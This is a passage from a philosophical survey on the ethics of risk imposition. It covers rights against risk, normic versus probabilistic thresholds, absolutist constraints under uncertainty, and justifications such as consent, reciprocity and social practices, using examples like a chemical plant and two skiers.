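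Smith has to add some details to apply his thesis to the pond and the river. The neighbour might take in more or less of the chemical depending on how he uses the pond water. If an amount at the upper end of the normal range is enough to kill him, his death would need no special explanation. The same may be true of each person who uses the river. The man would then infringe one right by using the pond and a million by using the river, which is the result McCarthy wanted.

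The table shows how many rights the man infringes under each thesis, leaving aside any right against actual harm. It uses McCarthy's figures and covers the case where the drive puts only Jones at risk.

| Act | Risk to each person | Risk Thesis | High-Risk Thesis, by probability | Normic High-Risk Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, six chambers | 1 in 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Roulette, a million chambers | 1 in a million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
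| Sunday drive | 1 in a million | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pond | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| River, open to everyone | 1 in a million | A million | 0 | A million |
| River behind a high fence | 1 in a million | A million | 0 | 0 |

### A fence along the river

The last row is a problem for Smith, and he raises it himself. Suppose a high fence protects the river and trespassers face prosecution. If someone were harmed, we would need to know how they got past the fence and why they were willing to try. The harm might then be abnormal enough that the man infringes nobody's right by pouring the chemical into the river. He would still infringe his neighbour's right by pouring it into the pond, so other things being equal, he should choose the river.

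A fence would normally make deaths less likely, but the chance that somebody dies can still be 63% if we suppose that the chemical is deadlier to anyone who reaches the water, or that more people live nearby. Smith could avoid this result by raising the threshold of abnormality until the fenced river counted as a high risk, but many everyday activities would then count as high risks too.

Smith replies that the man would not be fully responsible for a death, because the death would be partly due to the victim's decision to climb the fence. He adds that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop trying to explain this by individual rights alone. Only the Risk Thesis could explain it that way, and he rejects it because of what it implies about making toast.

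This position is reasonable, but it weakens his case against a probability threshold. If we can say that pouring the chemical into a fenced river is worse for reasons other than rights, a defender of the ordinary High-Risk Thesis can say the same about an open river. Smith's thesis still has the advantage of giving the people along an open river a complaint of their own. But the people who climb fences to reach rivers are often children, and if one of them will probably be harmed despite the fence, it is hard to see why the fence should leave them all without a complaint.

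### Harms that strike at random

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise a related problem for Smith's theory that people making decisions may ignore possible outcomes that are abnormal enough. They imagine someone choosing between paints for a playground, one of which causes cancer in children with a certain genetic condition. They argue that if the condition is abnormal but common, the theory allows the decision-maker to ignore a harm that will quite probably happen. If they are right, the Normic High-Risk Thesis implies that using the paint might not infringe the children's rights.

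They also argue that the worst outcomes can be the most abnormal ones. For example, some building materials give off radon, a radioactive gas, usually in small amounts. Very high levels would be both more abnormal and more dangerous.

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that whether an outcome is abnormal depends on the evidence. If all we know about some building material is that radon levels are low on average, then a high level in one sample wouldn't need any special explanation. It would need one if we had tested the sample thoroughly and found nothing. If the person choosing the paint knows that many children have the condition, it would hardly need a special explanation if one of them got cancer. Smith accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extremely bad outcomes. His example is a shopper whose car might hit an envoy's on the way to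 the supermarket, causing peace talks to fail and a nuclear war to begin. He thinks the shopper is entitled to ignore this possibility, and it would be strange if the possibility meant that driving to the supermarket infringed everybody's rights.

But if statistics alone can't make a harm abnormal, many everyday harms may be normal. The exhaust fumes from the Sunday drive contain substances that cause cancer, and there is a tiny chance that the little Jones breathes in will damage a cell in a way that leads to cancer. If he later died from this, his death would not have to be explained by a fault in the car or a mistake by the driver. It would be a matter of chance, like which chamber holds the bullet. Jones's exposure to the fumes seems very much like a lottery, and Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that all the outcomes of a lottery are equally normal, however much they differ in probability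 and severity.

Smith would then have to say that the Sunday driver imposes a high normic risk on Jones and so infringes his right. Since Smith also assumes that pleasure can't justify infringing a right, it would be wrong to go for a drive just for pleasure. He could answer that a cancer from such a small dose would need a special explanation, but he would have to say what that explanation could be, other than bad luck. Making toast doesn't raise this problem, because a toaster has to malfunction before it kills anyone next door, but many other small risks people impose on one another don't depend on a malfunction.

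### A bomb that almost nothing could set off

One argument for the normic account uses a pair of examples from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. In one, a bomb in a crowded area will explode only if a particular set of numbers comes up in a lottery. In the other, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the King speaks a complete sentence of Polish in his next public speech. Pritchard puts the chance of an explosion at one in 14 million in both cases, but thinks the lottery bomb is riskier. The normic account explains why, since any set of lottery numbers is as normal as any other, but each of the other three events would need a lot of explanation.

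The second bomb also seems to be a counterexample to the Normic High-Risk Thesis. Suppose a man builds it for fun and keeps it in his own flat, just behind the wall from Jones's bed, and nothing else could set it off. If it killed Jones, the explanation would have to be at least as elaborate as that of a fatal toaster fire. So, on this thesis, if the man does not infringe Jones's right by making toast, he does not infringe it by building the bomb. Yet Jones or the police could surely break down the door to disarm it, the state could punish the man, and his enjoyment would be no defence. Smith relied on these same signs to conclude that low-risk roulette infringes a right. Either the signs are less reliable than he thinks, or roulette differs from making toast in some way other than whether a resulting death would need explanation.

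### How to describe the act, and why explanation should matter

How much explanation a harm needs also depends on how we describe the act. A fire would be abnormal if Anna "makes toast", but not if she "uses a toaster with a frayed cord next to a curtain". Smith says the right descriptions are fairly clear in his own examples, but admits that harder cases may need a more principled way of choosing them. Judging by the evidence helps a little, since the second description is fair if Anna can see the cord. But if she bought the toaster second-hand and never looked at it closely, Smith would have to decide whether to include its age in the description, and whether a fire in an old toaster would need explaining. A probability threshold faces a similar difficulty, because the chance of a fire also depends on which facts we include. Smith's account therefore doesn't remove the problem that Burri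 raised about numbers, though it may sometimes be easier to see that a harm would need explaining than to say how probable it is.

Smith only sketches why we should have a right against normic risk in particular. If Anna's toaster caused a fatal fire, the death would be partly due to faulty wiring or a gas leak that she didn't know about and couldn't control, so she wouldn't be fully responsible for it. If a roulette player killed somebody, he would be fully responsible, however many guns he had chosen from. So a low normic risk limits how much we can blame on the agent in a way that a low probability doesn't.

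This makes the thesis less mysterious, as Smith says, but doesn't establish it. A person can infringe someone's right while sharing responsibility for the harm. If a man leaves a pit uncovered and a careless walker falls in, the walker is partly responsible, but may still have had a right that the man cover the pit. We would need a further reason to think our rights against risk cover only harms for which the other person would be fully responsible.

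Smith mentions in a footnote that we could accept both versions of the High-Risk Thesis, so that a risk infringes a right if it is high in either sense. This would deal with harms that are probable for a particular person but would still need a special explanation. It wouldn't help with the fenced river, where each person's risk is low in both senses, or with the bomb behind Jones's wall. The Risk Thesis implies that each of these acts infringes a right, but it also implies that making toast does.

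## How a ban on harming applies when harm is only possible

Someone who thinks that no right against risk gives the correct verdict in both the bomb and the toaster cases can follow Thomson and deny that there is such a right. But they probably still believe in a constraint against killing, and they need to know whether it covers acts that might not kill anyone. If a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, may the surgeon take a 1% risk of killing one to save the five, or a 50% risk?

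### The dilemma for absolute bans

The question is hardest for absolutists, who think that no amount of good could justify certain acts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to punish people for crimes you know they didn't commit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely a defendant's innocence must be before such a ban applies. If any chance of innocence is enough, no court may punish anyone, because the evidence could always be misleading. If innocence has to be certain, the ban never applies, for the same reason. A judge could then jail someone who was 99% likely to be innocent if that did enough good.

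The same choice arises for a ban on killing. If the ban covers only acts that are certain to kill, it doesn't cover Russian roulette, even with five of the six chambers loaded. If it covers every act with any chance of killing, it forbids Ben to drive to the shops. So giving up the Risk Thesis doesn't remove the paralysis problem, because an absolute ban on killing can lead to paralysis by itself.

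Absolutists could restrict the ban to intentional killing. Ben could then drive, because he doesn't intend to kill anyone. But a roulette player who only wants a thrill doesn't intend to kill anyone either, so the ban would permit the game too. Huemer adds that people can be unsure whether an intentional act is of the forbidden kind. A soldier who shoots at a man intends to hit him, but may not know whether the man is a combatant or a civilian. If the ban is on intentionally killing the innocent, we still need to know how probable the man's innocence must be for the ban to apply.

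### Two skiers and a threshold

The obvious repair is to apply the ban when the probability of breaking it is high enough. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object with the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, but we can't be sure whether he means to kill them. Suppose that we may shoot him if he does, but not if he has no idea what he is about to cause, and that being 95% sure of his intent is enough.

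Now suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people and each 96% likely to be a murderer. Each shooting passes the test, so each is permitted. But the chance that both skiers are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so shooting both fails the test and is not permitted, even though it is just shooting one and then the other.

Two acts are sometimes permissible separately but not together. In one of Huemer's examples, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off. The skiers are different, because shooting the first has no effect on whether the second is a murderer or on how many people he will kill. Demanding more certainty does not help either. For two shootings to have a 95% chance of both being justified, each would need about a 97.5% chance, and for a hundred shootings to have a 95% chance of all being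 justified, each would need about a 99.95% chance.

We could add the risks a person has already taken to the new one, so that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Ten people would then die because of what happened on another slope. Huemer points out that a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure in its next trial, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. If we counted everybody's convictions together, hardly any criminal justice system would be permissible. Even if each person convicted had only a one in 20,000 chance of being innocent, we would expect a million convictions to include 50 innocent people.

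In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty affects every theory that judges each act separately by a fixed limit on its risks, whether the limit is on probability or on expected harm. No such theory can permit some risks, forbid others, and always treat a series of acts the same way as a morally equivalent single act. The proof doesn't cover theories that compare an act with the alternatives.

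The threshold also needs a value. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asks how an act with a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise could be entirely permissible if the same act would be strictly wrong at 0.28. He derives a threshold from the principle that we shouldn't choose an option when another is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some. Suppose I might have promised to help Petunia paint her house, but would rather go to a game. If keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than missing any, then by this principle I should paint if the chance that I promised is at least 50%. This answer is principled, but a 50% limit on the risk of killing would not rule out Russian roulette with two bullets in six chambers, where the risk is one in three.

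### What each person may object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, think that the skiers case doesn't refute a threshold if the constraint depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. On their view, each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he is innocent and we are about to kill him. Nobody faces the combined 8% chance, so nobody can object to it, and we may shoot both.

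This removes the contradiction in the skiers' case. It doesn't help when both risks fall on the same person, and it gives strange results when the victims are chosen at random. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can end the war using any of three tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian. He can bomb a building that holds either 500 civilians or 500 combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians, and then destroy that city.

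| | Shoot the brother | Bomb the building | Destroy a random city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest risk to any one civilian | 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of killing any civilians | 10.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0.101 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

If the constraint forbids imposing more than a 10% risk on any individual, shooting the brother is absolutely wrong, but the other two tactics may be permissible. A soldier who had to target either the brother or a city would then have to target the city. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can avoid this conclusion if they are not absolutists, because they could then let the number of deaths outweigh the slightly greater risk to the brother. According to Tarsney, they say that "hardly any (secular) contemporary deontologist" is an absolutist.

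Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives an example that is harder to answer in this way. If you drive to buy running shoes, you will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill somebody, but each person on earth has only about a one in seven billion chance of being the victim. Surely you may not go. One could explain this without a constraint, since shoes aren't worth a life. But suppose the drive would save two people. A constraint on killing would normally forbid killing one stranger to save two others, and it is hard to believe that the drive is permissible merely because nobody knows beforehand who the stranger will be. Tenenbaum points out that if the virus kills, you will have wronged a particular person, and you could have foreseen that there would be such a person.

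### Counting how many could die

A probability threshold, which lets us ignore any small enough chance of breaking a duty, also takes no account of how many people each act could kill. Barrington (2023) raises this objection in *Absolutist AI*, which recommends building absolute prohibitions into AI systems. If a one in ten million chance is small enough to ignore, it is small enough whether the act might kill one person or a billion, so the threshold gives us no reason to prefer risking one life over risking a billion.

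Barrington proposes multiplying the probability of killing by the number of people who would be killed, and only then rounding. Suppose each killing counts as 1 and we round to the nearest 0.1. A one in ten million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the driver may weigh up the trip in the ordinary way. The same chance of killing a billion people comes to 100, so no amount of convenience can justify it. The rule also ranks Huemer's three tactics in the right order.

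Rounding doesn't solve the problem of the two skiers. On the same scale, shooting one skier comes to 0.04 and rounds to zero, but shooting both comes to 0.08 and rounds to 0.1. Barrington notices that someone could also split a killing that is certain into many small risks, and suggests rounding more finely for agents who have already taken some. Finer rounding would stop a would-be murderer, but it would also prevent us from saving the people below the second skier, and it would bring back Huemer's problem about juries.

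Barrington also describes a case in which an absolutist seems to act against his own principles. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He aims a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her but prevent many other deaths. If it is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only give her a small fright, and nobody else is in danger. If Ronnie knows where the bullet is, he shouldn't pull the trigger, whichever chamber it is in. But he doesn't know, the 1% risk to Amber rounds to zero, and pulling the trigger might save many people, so he should pull it. Barrington denies that this makes absolutists irrational, but it is odd that Ronnie should do something he would have to refuse to do if he looked inside the gun.

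### Discounting the wrong by its probability

These troubles come from combining an absolute ban with a threshold probability below which it doesn't apply. Huemer therefore recommends giving up absolute bans. If a finite weight *W* counts against an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, then a weight of *p* × *W* counts against an act that has a probability *p* of doing so. Lazar (2018), in *In Dubious Battle*, likewise finds "insurmountable obstacles" to a threshold and thinks deontologists would do better to adapt decision theory, the general theory of choice under uncertainty.

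Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as failing to save 50, and killing a murderer to stop him has no weight. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, so shooting one has the equivalent of two lives against it (0.04 × 50) and ten in its favour. Shooting both has four against it and twenty in its favour. The answer is the same whether we consider the shootings separately or together, and for any number of skiers. It changes only if each skier is more than 20% likely to be innocent.

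Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that multiplying by probabilities need not commit us to consequentialism, the view that we should always bring about the best outcome, because the numbers only measure how strongly our reasons support an act, and those reasons can include duties. In this example, nobody may kill one innocent person to save five, or even forty-nine.

When harm is only possible, we can discount moral considerations by their probability, but the result depends on which considerations we discount. In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar distinguishes discounting verdicts about what would be permissible if we knew the facts from discounting the reasons behind those verdicts. An example of Jackson's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why the distinction matters. A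 doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will probably relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which. Drug A is certainly not the best choice, while B and C each have an even chance of being the best, so a doctor who only wanted to minimise the chance of a wrong choice would gamble with the patient's life. She should obviously prescribe A, because a lingering skin complaint is much less bad than death.

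Tarsney objects that discounting gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. It certainly gives up absolute bans, since an infinite *W* would make *p* × *W* infinite for any chance of harm, and Ben would have to stay at home. Even a very large finite weight causes trouble. Pruss (2022), in *Another Thought on Consequentializing*, supposes that we shouldn't break a certain constraint even to save a million lives. Someone could save ten thousand people by an act that is 99% likely to be morally harmless but has a 1% chance of being forbidden by the constraint. Since 1% of a million is ten thousand, discounting seems to require letting ten thousand people die, which Pruss finds very implausible. Pruss's agent is unsure about morality rather than about the facts, but the arithmetic is the same.

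### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists have no reason to multiply the wrongness of an act by its probability. Investors multiply returns by their probabilities because they want as much money as possible, but deontologists don't think of moral rules as ways to maximize something. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that taking a 10% chance of saying something false is a tenth as disrespectful as lying.

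Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to kinds of intentional acts, and that uncertainty changes which kind of act a person performs. His sample rules are that one ought not to kill, that one may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good, and that one may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. The boundaries between killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are vague, like many other boundaries, so there needn't be an exact probability at which a risk becomes impermissible. Suppose I may not shoot at my attacker because I would probably hit a bystander. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that I still may not shoot if aiming a millimetre to one side would lower the risk very slightly. If we instead discount harms by their probability, there must be some case in which aiming a millimetre to one side makes the shot permissible.

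An act that counts as endangering someone may also be less likely to harm them than an act that doesn't. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a passenger by driving him home than by firing a few bullets at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him. This view fits million-chamber roulette much better than *p* × *W* does. But Tenenbaum doesn't give a general test for which acts count as endangering. He suggests that driving doesn't count partly because it is an essential means to so many other activities, which is close to the explanation from Nozick that Smith doubted.

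Tenenbaum considers an absolute rule that we may kill only people we know to be culpable attackers. If a 4% doubt about each skier means we don't know that he is a murderer, the rule forbids shooting either of them. This is consistent, but twenty people die as a result. If we do know that each skier is a murderer, we may shoot them both. But in a long enough war, a soldier who knew each time that he was shooting a culpable attacker could still expect to have made a mistake at some point.

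Tenenbaum responds by accepting that each act in a series can be permissible even though the whole series is not. In his example, a man sometimes takes his dog to an office where a colleague has a severe allergy. The dog is dangerous to her only if they get stuck in the lift together, so he may bring it occasionally. Then he becomes the lift operator and spends all day in the lift with his dog. No single ride is riskier than before, but he may not bring the dog every day. This seems right, because a few visits are harmless enough and it matters little which days he chooses. The response seems less plausible for the second skier, because ten people will die if we decide that one shooting was our limit.

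### When the good is uncertain too

A threshold deontologist might hold that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to save 1,000 others, but not to save fewer. Usually, both the killing and the rescue are uncertain. If we weight each by its probability, an act is permissible when the expected number of lives saved is at least 1,000 times the expected number of people killed.

| Chance of killing one person | Chance that the rescue works | People who must be in danger |
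|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 50% | 200 |
| 100% | 1% | 100,000 |

The last row is hard to accept because it allows someone to kill an innocent person for a plan that has a 99% chance of failing. Requiring that the rescue be likely to work would add another probability threshold, with the same trouble over repeated acts. A hundred independent plans of this kind, each too unlikely to work on its own, would together have about a 63% chance of saving at least one group of 100,000 people.

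Small risks cause the opposite problem. Suppose the threshold for killing is a thousand lives, and Ben's drive has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. The drive then has to be worth a ten-thousandth of a life. At $10 million a life, that is $1,000, far more than a trip to the shops is worth. A threshold that seems reasonable for deliberate killing therefore forbids ordinary driving when applied to accidents. The best reply is that accidental killing is a less serious wrong and should have a lower threshold. With a threshold of two lives, the trip has to be worth only $2.

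A lower threshold for accidents would permit some risks that Tenenbaum rules out. In another of his examples, a driver is taking food to a town with a famine, and the quickest way is across farmland where he wouldn't see a child in front of his truck. He should cross during the harvest, when children must keep out. Tenenbaum assumes he may not cross during the school holidays, when many children play there, even if the food might arrive too late by road. Suppose crossing has a 20% chance of killing a child, and taking the road has a 10% chance of losing 500 lives. That is 0.2 expected deaths against 50, so the driver may cross unless an accidental killing counts for more than 250 lives. But if it counts for that much, Ben's trip to the shops has to be worth $250. With these invented numbers, I think it is easier to doubt Tenenbaum's verdict about the truck than to tell Ben to stay at home.

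### Whether the constraint needs a right against risk

A constraint against killing can make an act wrong even if nobody is ever hurt, and even if people have no right against risk. Suppose the sleeper has only a right not to be killed. The player can't know how the game will end, so that right still gives the player a strong reason not to do anything that might kill the sleeper. This explanation improves on Thomson's, which mentions the high risk but no right of the sleeper's. It also explains why imposing a small risk can be wrong when there is no reason to impose it.

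A ban on harming can explain why a knife-thrower needs his assistant's consent even when every knife will miss. He can't know beforehand that they will miss, so until she waives her right not to be harmed, the risk of hitting her counts against throwing.

The explanation works less well once the danger has passed. The sleeper's right not to be killed explains why the player should have put the gun down, but the player never infringed it. If the sleeper has a complaint that the witness lacks, he must have been entitled to something more, such as having the player give his life proper weight when deciding what to do. That entitlement would be very close to a right against unjustified risk. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch also come close to such a right, since they base the constraint on what each person may object to before anyone knows whether the act will wrong them.

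## What could make it permissible to put others at risk

If people have a right against unjustified risk, the scope of that right depends on what counts as a justification. Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town of 20,000 people. The plant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 200 residents, whom nobody can identify beforehand. Each resident therefore faces a one in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 a year, or ten over the 50 years the plant will run. But the plant will probably kill nobody, because the chance of any leak in that time is about 5%.

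### Forbidding the risk, or letting the company pay

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) considered setting a limit on expected harm, below which people could impose risks without violating anyone's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a limit. Most people would also rather lose a pin than face a one in 100,000 chance of death.

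Nozick saw three possible policies if there is no limit. The town could forbid the plant and punish the company for running it, even if it never leaked. It could allow the plant on condition that the company compensate anyone it harmed, as under McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule. Or it could require the company to compensate everyone it put at risk, as under McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule.

If a life is worth $10 million, the company would owe $2 billion after a leak under the second policy, and $100 a year to each resident under the third. Both policies would cost the company an average of $2 million a year. Nozick noticed that people could turn each arrangement into the other. Residents who received $100 a year could pool the money to compensate the victims of a leak. If the company paid only after a death, a resident could sell the right to her death payment to a firm that bought many such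 rights, and spend the money while she was alive.

Nozick had several objections to allowing people to do anything as long as they compensate their victims. One is that people would live in fear. You might think someone who slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 was lucky. But if a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. A court could make him pay for your fear as well as your arm, but nobody would pay the other people who feared such attacks and escaped them. If the plant leaks, 19,800 residents will survive, and some of them will have feared a leak for years without compensation.

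The price may also be unfair. Suppose each resident would accept the risk for $100 a year, and the company would pay up to $500. If they negotiated, they would probably settle on a price in between. A rule that requires only full compensation gives the resident $100 and lets the company keep the whole $400 gain. The company also may not have $2 billion. Nozick asked why some people should bear the burdens of other people's freedom, but he also thought a society that banned every uninsured risk would hardly be free.

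He thought a general ban on imposing risks without consent was no better. Getting agreement first is often impossible or too burdensome, as McCarthy also said of motorists, so a ban would deprive everyone of the benefits of many worthwhile activities. It would also restrict people who would never have hurt anyone, such as a driver with epilepsy who might never have an accident.

It can also be unclear what to ban. Suppose there are thirty small plants in a valley, and together they frighten people who wouldn't worry about any one of them. Closing them all would go too far, but there may be no obvious reason to close one rather than another. Somebody would have to decide which plants were valuable enough to keep, but in the state of nature Nozick was writing about, nobody has the authority to decide this.

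Nozick proposed a Principle of Compensation. If people forbid an activity because it might harm them, they must compensate anyone whom the ban leaves at a disadvantage compared with a normal life. For example, people who want a driver with epilepsy off the road should help to pay for taxis. But Nozick thought that residents near a factory could forbid a dangerous but efficient process without compensating the owner, who has other ways to make a living. However, the principle determines only who must pay for a ban. It applies to risks "serious enough to justify prohibition", and Nozick had found no way to tell which risks those are.

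### Asking everyone first

If every resident agreed to the plant, most of Nozick's objections would disappear. The residents could negotiate a fair price, and anybody who expected to be frightened could ask for more or refuse. But in a town of 20,000, somebody will refuse. Even if each resident were 99.9% likely to agree and decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about one in 500 million. Residents would also have a reason to hold out, because the last to sign could demand most of what the plant was worth.

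The problem extends beyond industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that a rule of actual consent would let any resident stop anyone else from driving in the town. People would block one another's plans, creating "a society of stalemates". A majority vote would avoid this, but the residents who lost would not have consented.

Agreement does not always make it permissible to put someone at risk, either. Steigleder discusses a worker who accepts exposure to dangerous chemicals because he has no other way to feed his family. His choice may be rational, like a dying patient's choice to accept risky surgery. But the surgeon has no safer way to help the patient, whereas the employer may easily be able to make the work safer. Steigleder concludes that the worker's agreement does not entitle the employer to expose him. By the same reasoning, a poor town's vote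 for a plant would not justify the company in leaving out a cheap safety valve.

People rarely consent to the risks others impose on them, so defenders of consent often ask what people *would* agree to. *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* accepts appeals to this hypothetical consent only in some cases, and only if the people imposing the risk and the people exposed to it share an adequate basic structure, meaning roughly a society's main institutions. The residents might share courts, taxes and a health service with the company's owners. But if the wind blows towards a village across the border, the villagers may share none of these, so their hypothetical consent would be much harder to establish.

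Philosophers also disagree about what people would choose. John Rawls and John Harsanyi each imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximize their expected well-being. Harsanyi's rule would allow the plant if the average benefit was great enough, but Rawls's might focus on the people who would be worst off if it leaked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that either thought experiment helps much with actual risks, because not knowing who you are is so different from not knowing whether a valve will fail.

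### Trading risks

Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a general exchange, in which each person may impose normal risks of death on others and must accept similar risks from them. For example, Anna and Ben endanger each other by driving. Neither has to ask the other's permission or keep track of the risks each imposes, and both are better off than if nobody could drive.

Nozick thought it would be fairer to pay for each risk, but he admitted that working out all the payments would be enormously cumbersome. His main worry about Fried's scheme was that a child who dies in a road accident never gets to impose comparable risks on others. It doesn't help much that every adult once faced the same danger as a child, because the child who died never benefited from being allowed to impose risks in return.

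Steigleder is also sceptical about reciprocity. Pedestrians who never drive pose the same problem for it as the Amish farmers did for Oberdiek, because it is hard to tell whether an exchange of different risks is equal. It is even harder with the plant, because its owners may live a hundred miles away and the residents are unlikely to do anything that exposes the owners to a one in 100,000 chance of death each year. To find a fair exchange, we would have to count benefits as well as risks, including what the residents gain from the chemical industry as a whole.

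In Song's version of the High-Risk Thesis, reciprocity, consent or the prevention of disaster can justify a high risk. This more flexible version explains why the plant's purpose matters. Consent and reciprocity seem unlikely to justify the plant, but preventing a disaster might, if the plant was going to make chlorine for a region where people were dying from dirty water. That justification would not apply if the plant made nail polish.

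But Song requires a justification of this kind only for high risks. If the nail polish company made its plant slightly safer, the risk might fall just below the threshold. The residents would then lose their whole claim to a justification, although the plant could still kill 200 of them.

### A practice that benefits the people exposed

Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, even a small one. This right holds unless something overrides it, as when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

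Hansson's condition builds on reciprocity, but the exchange can include different kinds of risks and benefits. A resident who never drives can still gain from ambulances and from lorries that bring food to the shops. The condition also explains why the Sunday driver may go out for pleasure while the man with the million-chamber revolver may not play roulette. Jones benefits from a practice of letting people drive, even if that particular drive does him no good, but he gains nothing from a practice of letting people point guns at him.

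The condition is stricter than requiring total benefits to exceed total costs. Suppose the plant is worth $50 million a year to customers in distant cities and exposes the residents to a risk valued at $2 million a year. Hansson would not allow the plant if the residents got nothing in return, however large the surplus. He might allow it if the company hired local people, paid taxes that improved the town's hospital, and belonged to an industry whose products the residents used. The system might also have to make up for inequalities caused by illness and disability, so the company could owe extra protection to a resident with weak lungs.

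Whether the residents benefit depends on what we compare their situation with. Nearly everyone is better off than they would be in a world with no chemical industry, so by that comparison almost any plant would pass. But the residents are probably worse off than they would be if the plant were ten miles further away, and by that comparison hardly any plant could be built near anyone. Neither comparison seems right. It might be better to compare their situation with what it would be under other fair ways of locating and running such plants, but then the answer would depend mostly on what counts as fair.

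A related danger is excusing a bad plant because it belongs to a good industry. Steigleder, whose view is similar here, distinguishes a practice from the acts within it. A market economy may need financial markets, for example, but that doesn't justify every risk that traders impose on outsiders. Likewise, the residents might benefit from a chemical industry but not from this company's decision to save money on valves. Hansson's condition should therefore apply to the safety rules as well as to the industry.

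### Risks to freedom and risks to well-being

Steigleder argues that every person has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", and also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. He includes the second right because a ban on all risky acts would treat the people exposed as more important than the people acting, although everyone is sometimes in each position. But he puts the burden of justification on the person acting, who can decide whether to go ahead, while the people exposed can only wait.

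Steigleder then divides risks into two types. *F-risks*, or risks to freedom, are generally permitted because banning them would restrict people too much. Some threaten only modest or repairable harm. Someone with a bad cold need not stay away from other people, and a woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can replace it, though not if it is a signed first edition. Other F-risks could be fatal, but the people who impose them can control them well enough by taking care. He counts driving and using gas stoves among these.

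All other risks are *W-risks*, or risks to well-being. They are forbidden unless the people exposed consent, more important rights take priority, or the risks are part of a social practice that prevents greater ones. Because the plant could kill a great many people at once, it imposes a W-risk even if the company seems able to control the danger. More important rights can't justify this risk, since Steigleder applies that exception only to emergencies, not to practices that permanently endanger people. That leaves the exception for social practices that prevent greater risks, which he calls "normative inevitability".

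To meet this condition, the practice must leave each person's rights better protected overall, despite the risk. Society must also insure everyone against the harm, with the people who benefit most paying most. The people who bear the greatest risks, or at least their descendants, must have a real chance of moving out of that group. A fertilizer plant might qualify if it helped feed the residents and the other conditions were met. A nail polish plant might bring the town jobs and cheaper nail polish, which Hansson could count as advantages, but it is harder to see how it would protect anybody's rights.

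This is a demanding standard for the plant, but Steigleder's standard for driving is lenient. He argues that drivers who pay attention can be sufficiently certain of not killing pedestrians who obey the rules. But tyres burst and drivers faint, so some of a country's millions of careful drivers will kill people. If that much control is enough, a well-run workshop that could kill only its nearest neighbour would also be permitted to impose an F-risk, and its owner wouldn't need to show that the neighbour benefited. Two hundred such workshops could impose as much expected harm as the plant, yet each would be permissible for a reason that doesn't apply to the plant.

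### Before or after the fact

Hansson and Steigleder both require the plant to benefit the people it endangers. But if it leaks, it will kill 200 people. Whether it benefits everyone therefore depends on whether we consider each person's prospects beforehand or what happens to them in the end.

Contractualists have discussed this question in most detail. Like Oberdiek's test, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires acts to be justifiable to each person separately, so we may not add up many people's small benefits to outweigh one person's great loss. For example, we should save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone acts, while *ex post* contractualists compare the outcomes. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended the *ex post* view. Johann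 Frick argued for the *ex ante* view in 2015, and Rüger writes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that Scanlon changed his position after reading an earlier version of Frick's article.

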